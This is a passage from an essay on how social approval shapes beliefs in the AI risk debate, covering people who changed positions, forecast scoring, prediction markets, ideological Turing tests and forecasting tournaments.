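Kokotajlo and his co-authors also didn't clearly lose standing when they reported slower progress. The February post received 148 likes and the November post 209, but November's news was also more dramatic. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the group they belong to. LessWrong readers also rewarded a less alarming message in August 2025, when Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* scored 170 points. The post reported that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year hadn't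 happened.

### People who changed sides

Yudkowsky changed his position much more. In 1998 he favoured a rush to superhuman AI, which Justen quotes him calling the "Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was working on how to make such an AI benevolent, and after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a complete shutdown. He moved away from what his friends in 1998 believed, and most of the people who now admire him for his warnings started following him later.

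Karnofsky's change of mind is harder to interpret. In 2012 he published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2016 his organization, Open Philanthropy, made the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants. He joined Anthropic in 2025, so the change evidently didn't harm his career. Other leading effective altruists changed their minds in the same years. They may all have been persuaded by the same arguments, or some may have followed the rest.

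Some sceptics have also said publicly that they were wrong or out of date. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that they had come close, citing a forecasting contest in which AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes such a system, so he may gain from his new opinion, but anyone can check the rankings. He changed his mind about what AI can do, not about whether it will kill people. Caplan accepts that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and still scoffs at the idea of extinction.

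Émile Torres, who helped coin the label TESCREAL, spent years writing about existential risk as a supporter of the movement Torres now criticises, before moving towards the ethicists. Such a move probably loses a person some friends and wins them others. To judge whether approval caused it, we would need to know whether Torres's doubts came before the new friends.

Someone who resigns can lose more than someone who only changes their opinion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that his shares in the company would have vested two months later. Giving them up is good evidence that he is sincere, although he still has shares in OpenAI. It is also consistent with signalling commitment to an audience, and his post had more than 115 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied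 that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Resigning without telling anyone would be better evidence against a social motive, but a researcher who sincerely wants to warn the public has to speak publicly.

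## Changing what a group rewards

In *Crony Beliefs*, Simler argues that studying logic, statistics and common biases to guard against crony beliefs doesn't address their cause, because the people around the believer will keep rewarding the same beliefs.

He returns to Acme, the company that employs Robert, the mayor's nephew, to please the town council. A well-meaning executive notices that Robert and several others do poor work, and brings in checklists and quarterly reviews. Either Acme fires them and the council punishes the company, or managers who know why Robert is there work harder to protect him. A person who learns critical thinking on her own faces a similar choice. She can drop a crony belief and lose her friends' approval, or work harder to defend it against her own sharper judgement.

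Simler would rather change how people judge one another. If a whole group learned to reason better together, members who argued carelessly would look foolish to their friends. His example is LessWrong, whose members he says have agreed to judge each other by their accuracy, or at least by behaviour that usually goes with it.

He may be too pessimistic about teaching people one at a time. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, researchers randomly selected some of 1,011 people to receive a large set of facts for and against gun control and a small incentive to learn them. Their opinions became more moderate, and the change lasted at least a month, although nobody had changed what their friends thought. But a month may be too short for friends to notice and object.

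*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved people's forecasts of world events by 6 to 11 per cent. The forecasters were competing in tournaments that scored accuracy, so the result also fits Simler's view that better reasoning helps where other people reward it.

Hanson has a different reason to doubt that education is the answer. People may already have the balance of practical and social value they prefer, in which case lessons in accuracy would offer them something they don't much want. He suggests giving them other ways to get the same social rewards. He argues that teenagers smoke partly to show independence, so many won't stop until they have another way to show it. Likewise, a man who believes in alien spacecraft to seem independent might lose interest if his friends admired him as much for an unusual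 hobby. A group could also let members prove their loyalty by helping one another move house.

Hanson's other suggestion is to delegate decisions to institutions, such as political parties and academic journals, where social pressure favours accuracy more. For example, a man's opinion about inflation may still be a crony belief, but it does less harm if a central bank sets interest rates and its economists lose standing when they forecast badly. Hanson offers both suggestions as possibilities, without evidence that either has worked.

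### Scoring public forecasts

People who make vague predictions seldom have to admit a mistake. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "this might happen" can mean a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that it almost did, or that it will eventually. Stating a probability and a date makes both excuses harder to use.

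Tournament organisers can then calculate a Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Maya, who fears extinction from AI, and her accelerationist brother Sam both forecast whether a company will release a new model by June and whether parliament will pass an AI law by December. The company releases the model, but parliament doesn't pass the law.

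| | Maya's forecast | Maya's score | Sam's forecast | Sam's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes out | 90% | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 |
| The law fails | 90% | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 | 60% | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.41 | | 0.26 |

Anyone who answered 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both.

The score also discourages exaggeration, as the prizes for the debaters did. If Maya thinks the law has a 60 per cent chance but says 90 per cent to impress her friends, her expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33. In a group that admires low scores, she does best by saying what she thinks.

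### Betting and prediction markets

In a group with a betting norm, members expect anyone who makes a confident claim either to bet on it or to sound less confident. A prediction market lets strangers bet against each other. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 58 cents implies a chance of about 58 per cent. Someone who pays 70 cents for a contract on a candidate out of loyalty, when the true chance is 58 per cent, loses 12 cents on average to the seller.

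*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied $338 million of purchases on Kalshi, an American exchange, in the month before the 2024 election. People who traded only once put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Casual traders from Republican areas were about 7 percentage points more likely to back Republicans than other casual traders. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, the politics of their home area made no difference.

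Party loyalty seems to influence bets more when the stakes are small. In 2016 the exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Registered Republicans put 58 per cent of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36 per cent for registered Democrats.

Markets also forecast the 2024 presidential race better than models based on polls did. The four markets without a low limit on stakes had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, while the three models scored 0.241 to 0.252 (lower is better). That is roughly the gap between a steady forecast of 59 per cent for Trump, which would have scored about 0.17 because he won, and one of 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25. A single election can't show which of those estimates was better. Kalshi also did better in the seven battleground states, but these tend to swing together, so they aren't seven independent tests. In 24 House districts,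 where people bet less than $250,000 in total, one of the models beat the market.

These results show whose opinions set the price, but they don't show that betting makes people less partisan. People who trade hundreds of times may have cared more about money than about politics from the start. Crane and Strumpf also had to infer traders' politics from where they lived.

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) compared people on another exchange, Polymarket, who had bet only on Harris with those who had bet only on Trump. Among the biggest buyers, who had spent about $2,800 or more, the two groups later divided their bets among subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency in similar ways. Among the smallest buyers, who had spent about a dollar, the groups differed more. This is weak evidence about belief, because two people can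 bet on the same subjects and disagree about every outcome.

### Stating an opponent's view

The ideological Turing test rewards people for understanding their opponents. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed the test, and the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his procedure. He would join a chat room with five liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was pretending to be liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians. In Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan offers to bet that any libertarian with a doctorate from a leading university would fool more voters than Krugman.

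Members of a group often win approval by making the other side look stupid. Under this test, they get credit only for describing opponents as the opponents would describe themselves. A critic would fail by saying that doomers expect AI to lust after power. A doomer would fail by saying that accelerationists don't care who dies, and an accelerationist would fail by saying that ethicists just hate technology.

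The law professor Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, publicly tried to write as a liberal would, and most of those who responded thought he had failed. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he explains that the test was unfair because his readers knew who he was and were on their guard.

In recent experiments, people imitated their opponents well when their answers were mixed with those of real believers and the writers weren't identified. For *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford recruited 1,200 people in Britain who disagreed about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Half wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitation at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Writers understood their opponents well on all three subjects, and those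 who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. However, tolerant people may find the test easier, so this doesn't show that practising it makes anyone more tolerant.

Americans also did well in an experiment with 1,648 people, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Members of each party could write a convincing 100-word statement as a member of the other. Faking 100 words is much easier than faking an hour of answers, but if most people can already pass the short version, misunderstanding probably isn't what keeps these disputes going. Students did worse in a 1972 study that Econlib describes. Supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War rejected more of the statements the other side had written on their behalf than of those their own side had written.

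### Do forecasting tournaments make people more moderate?

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting changes people's political opinions. They recruited volunteers for a tournament lasting many months, then randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group that didn't (Harford, 2018, *Why good forecasters become better people*). Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

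By the end, forecasters held more moderate opinions than the control group on a range of policies. They also thought their opponents were less extreme. Harford and Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and training, both report the direction of these changes but not their size.

The control group matters because people with extreme opinions tend to become more moderate anyway. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* (Klein and Stavrova, 2023) reports this pattern among 16,238 people in the United States and the Netherlands who were surveyed over periods of up to 13 years. Without a control group, Mellers and her co-authors could have mistaken this moderation for an effect of forecasting.

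The experiment doesn't show why forecasters changed. Scoring may have made them more careful, or they may have discovered how little they knew once they looked into each question. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) compares tournaments to making people answer to an audience whose views are hard to guess. If the social explanation is right, answering to such an audience should also help, because people can't tailor their answers to views they don't know.

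Showing forecasters a wider range of opinions doesn't seem to be enough. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, studied 518 people who made forecasts and then read those of five supposed teammates. Those who read varied forecasts were no more accurate than those who read similar ones, and they felt less warmly towards conservatives (40 out of 100, compared with 46). Chen measured their feelings only once, so we can't tell which group's feelings changed, or in which direction.

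Becoming more moderate can also make a person less accurate, if the evidence strongly supports the side they are moving away from. People willing to forecast for months are unusual, so a tournament might do less for someone who enjoys belonging to a camp and doesn't want to take part in a tournament.

### When accuracy becomes a badge

Simler's own description of LessWrong points to the main weakness in his remedy. Readers usually can't see how accurate someone is, so they approve of behaviour that tends to go with accuracy, such as giving probabilities, citing studies and admitting doubt. Once that behaviour wins approval, people can copy it without becoming more accurate.

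Stating a p(doom) could work this way. Among people who worry about AI, giving a number shows that someone knows the vocabulary and takes the danger seriously, whether she spent a year on the estimate or picked one close to her friends'. Outsiders seldom give a number, so giving one also helps identify her as a member of the group.

People can also signal which group they belong to by mocking p(doom). An accelerationist who jokes about it shows that he is not a doomer, and an ethicist who dismisses it as a distraction shows her colleagues that she shares their priorities. These are guesses, but researchers could check them with the "Who said what?" method, by testing whether listeners confuse speakers who give a p(doom) with one another.

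A group that values reasoning can still go wrong if it rewards arguments for only one side. Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that when many people want to believe the same thing, others compete to supply the reasons they need, and the audience rewards them with money, attention and status. The audience needn't check these reasons carefully, because it already accepts the conclusion. Williams's main example is political media, and he calls the article speculative.

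In a group that prides itself on rigour, the people who supply arguments may need to write long essays full of figures, but they can still all argue for the same conclusion. Each camp has an audience that will welcome a new argument that AI will cause extinction, a new reason to think regulation will lead to deaths, or a new example of biased software. These audiences welcome good arguments as well as bad ones, so an argument's popularity doesn't show that it is a rationalisation. A better test is whether the group also rewards good arguments for conclusions it dislikes.

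In the Hear This Idea interview, Williams says that intelligence offers little protection, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. He notes that the most intelligent Americans are the most divided over climate change. But that could also be because they know more about which sources their side trusts. And when Stagnaro and colleagues repeated Kahan's gun-control experiment, numerate people were no more biased than others.

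### Badges that depend on a score

A badge is harder to fake if people have to earn it by predicting events correctly. Suppose a group gives the most respect to members with the lowest Brier scores, meaning the most accurate forecasts. Someone who cares only about respect still has to forecast well. Their forecasts may still be crony beliefs by Simler's definition, but the social reward gives them a reason to be accurate.

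This works only if the group can't choose questions it expects to do well on. Doomers could score themselves on questions about how fast AI improves, accelerationists on how many people find it useful, and ethicists on how many products turn out to be biased. All three might score highly without testing the claims their rivals dispute. Letting rivals pick some of the questions would make those claims harder to avoid.

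Scoring fails when nobody will ever learn the answer, or will learn it too late. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to calculate the scores, and each year that people survive is only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of extinction over the next 75 years, spread evenly. That is about 0.5 per cent a year, so her Brier score for each year that humanity survives is 0.005², or 0.000025. Sam, who thinks the chance is zero, scores 0. Even after 20 years the difference would be too small to affect anybody's reputation. If Maya's friends admire high estimates and Sam's admire low ones, scoring will do almost nothing to restrain either of them.

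Forecasters can score predictions about earlier events that bear on the danger, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, even the best questions about such events would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides. Other disputes, such as whether present harms deserve more attention than future ones, have no date by which they will be resolved.

People could use the ideological Turing test on these questions now, because it doesn't depend on an outcome. But Maya and Sam could each learn to argue the other's case perfectly and still have no way to find out who is right about extinction.
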